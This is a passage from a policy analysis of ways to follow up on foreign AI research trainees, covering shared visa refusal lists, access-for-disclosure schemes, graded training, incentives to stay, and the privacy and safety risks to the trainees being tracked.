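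Allies could also share lists of applicants they refuse. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed a public database of institutions, with a right of appeal, and closer information-sharing with allies, but not a joint blacklist of individual students. Governments have wide power to refuse visas, and British officials can already share data from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) with foreign governments.

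A shared list of refused applicants would stop people from trying one country after another, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose that 35,000 people apply, of whom 100 would later serve a weapons programme, and that officials in each of four allied countries would refuse 70 per cent of those 100 and 3 per cent of everyone else. If refused applicants try all four countries and each country decides independently, about 24 of the 100 will be shut out everywhere, and almost none of the others. If the first refusal binds all four countries, 70 of the 100 will be shut out, along with 1,047 of the others. Sharing would change less than this because officials who read similar files would often make the same mistakes even without a list, but a list would still be hard to defend without a proper appeal.

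### Continued access and graded training

A host could offer former trainees benefits in return for openness instead of threatening them. A fellow might keep an account on the host's computing cluster, or remain eligible for small grants, as long as she reported her employer and main projects.

Existing proposals of this kind apply to countries rather than individual trainees. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States give allies monitored access to its most advanced models in exchange for domestic steps against proliferation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving users in participating countries access to a jointly built model through a central service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes what a country might have to declare, including its total training compute, the type and size of its models, its safety tests and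 its limits on deployment. A country that missed a report, or whose computing did not match its declared work, would face closer scrutiny.

A version for individuals would let the host log what people did on its own systems and cut off access at once without going to court. But the Wuhan fellow could train her vehicle detector on a few local chips and use the host's cluster only for flood maps. The offer's appeal would also depend on how much people needed it. A researcher in a country with few chips might disclose a lot to keep an account, while someone at a rich Chinese laboratory would have little reason to. If the Wuhan fellow worked for a Chinese company, the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips might also require the host to get a licence.

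Graded training would reduce what trainees could take home. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argue that military applications of AI need protection even where the basic technology does not. A fellowship could adapt the graded vetting that Just Security proposes for company staff by starting everyone on open models and public data and letting only vetted people work with unreleased models. A cruder version from the House Select Committee on the CCP would bar or limit students from adversary countries in graduate courses that involve sensitive technology.

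The fellowship version is better because it protects particular secrets and leaves most teaching open. The host can also fully enforce it because everything happens on its own territory. But it doesn't stop trainees from becoming much better engineers by debugging open models for a year and taking those skills home.

### Helping trainees to stay

Several proposals would reduce the number of trainees who leave. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) suggested visas in AI-related fields for people who commit to ten years of work in the United States. They could choose their employers and would not need a company to sponsor them. Tamai (2024), in *STEM researchers from countries of concern*, argues that tightly screening every researcher from these countries would probably backfire. He wants the United States, Japan, India and Australia to offer special visas to the most able students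 from countries of concern. ASPI also favours visas that lead to residency, but only among partner countries, so its scheme would help to keep Indian trainees but not Chinese ones.

A small rise in the stay rate could considerably reduce the number of graduates who leave. If 83 per cent of 1,000 Chinese doctoral graduates stay, 170 leave. Raising the rate by five percentage points would cut that number by about 29 per cent, to 120, without anyone having to guess which graduates were dangerous. A graduate who kept a green card would also remain a "U.S. person" under American export rules if she later worked abroad.

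The offer appeals mostly to people who already want to stay, and does nothing about an army engineer on paid leave or a scholarship holder with a duty to return. The obvious sanction for breaking the ten-year commitment is loss of the visa, which means little to someone who breaks it by going home. Fischer and colleagues also warn that easier visas could help people who intend to transfer technology illegally. In 2021 they thought major visa reform unlikely, and American policy has since become more restrictive.

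### The measures compared

| Measure | Named proponent for AI? | Legal power | What officials could observe | Sanction | Cost to honest trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni reports | None found; inferred from nuclear fellowships | Fellowship terms | Only what people report | Loss of grants or later visas | Some time, and possible danger at home |
| Undertaking on military use | None found; inferred from export assurances | Contract, weak abroad | Openly declared jobs | The same | Fewer jobs, possible conflict with home law |
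| Home institution's assurance | None found; inferred from nuclear agreements | Exchange agreement | The institution's answers and public projects | End of the exchange | Punishment for other people's choices |
| Publication monitoring | ASPI and The Cipher Brief, in part | Little needed for public records | Papers and affiliations | Visa refusal, Entity List | Mistaken identity, self-censorship |
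| Access for disclosure | *The Open-Weight Paradox* and others, for countries only | Terms of access | Work on the host's own systems | Immediate loss of access | Less privacy at work |
| Shared refusal lists | NSCAI, for institutions only | Visa and data-sharing law | People who apply again | Refusal by several countries | One mistake closes many doors |
| Graded training | Just Security, for company staff | Employer rules, export law | Use of protected systems | Removal from the project | Narrower training |
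| Incentives to stay | CNAS and Tamai | Immigration law | Job and address while on a visa | Loss of the visa | Low, unless the commitment is long |

The last two measures have the firmest legal basis because they apply while the trainee is still in the host country. Publication monitoring is the most practical way to follow people who have left, provided officials treat a match as a reason to look further, not as proof.

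### Risks to the people followed

Follow-up could put trainees in danger. In 2023, China expanded its Counter-Espionage Law from state secrets to documents and data related to national security. A researcher in Wuhan who filled in a yearly form for an American agency might therefore commit a crime by describing her employer honestly. Her relatives could suffer too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security* warns that family members face punishment when someone does not comply, and calls this transnational repression. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants stronger penalties for such repression, but those would mostly protect people still in America.

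The draft treaty's offer of asylum might help a whistleblower who can leave the country. It could make things worse for everyone else, because any conversation with an interviewer who offers asylum and money would look like recruitment. A safer scheme would collect only the employer's name, or rely solely on published papers, but it would reveal much less about what people do.

Stored records could also be stolen. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A file showing which former trainees had answered Western officials, and what they had said, would be an obvious target.

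Privacy law gives trainees uneven protection. The US Privacy Act covers citizens and permanent residents, so a Chinese graduate in Wuhan generally has no right under it to see or correct a file. European data law protects people of any nationality when a European university holds their data, but it accepts consent only if it is freely given, which is doubtful when refusing means losing the fellowship. Private groups also collect such data. *These Chinese Researchers At U.S. Universities Have CCP Ties* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, describes an advocacy group's analysis of more than 10,000 Chinese scholars with current or recent posts at American institutions. A public scheme could at least give people a right of appeal.

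Tracking only Chinese trainees would also repeat the problem with nationality bans. FAS reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, wants immigrant scientists to "be judged on their personal actions". Follow-up could instead cover everyone who had access to a sensitive project, whatever their nationality. That would be fairer, and it would include an American who later moves to a laboratory in Beijing, which is close to the case that worries ASPI.

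Scientists' organisations have raised similar concerns about existing controls. The Australian Academy of Science's *2022 Critical Technologies List update* (2022) objected that the government might apply its list unreasonably to master's and doctoral students. In Australian Academy of Science and ATSE's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023 [Provisions]*, the academy and its technology and engineering counterpart later warned of self-censorship under the new export law. Follow-up could also lead to self-censorship. If former trainees learn that they can lose a visa over a paper with the wrong co-author, some will publish less or leave out an affiliation, and officials will no longer have the evidence they relied on. Naming the restricted countries and research areas in advance, as ASPI suggests, would spare honest researchers some of the guesswork, but it would also show a military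 laboratory which projects to hide.
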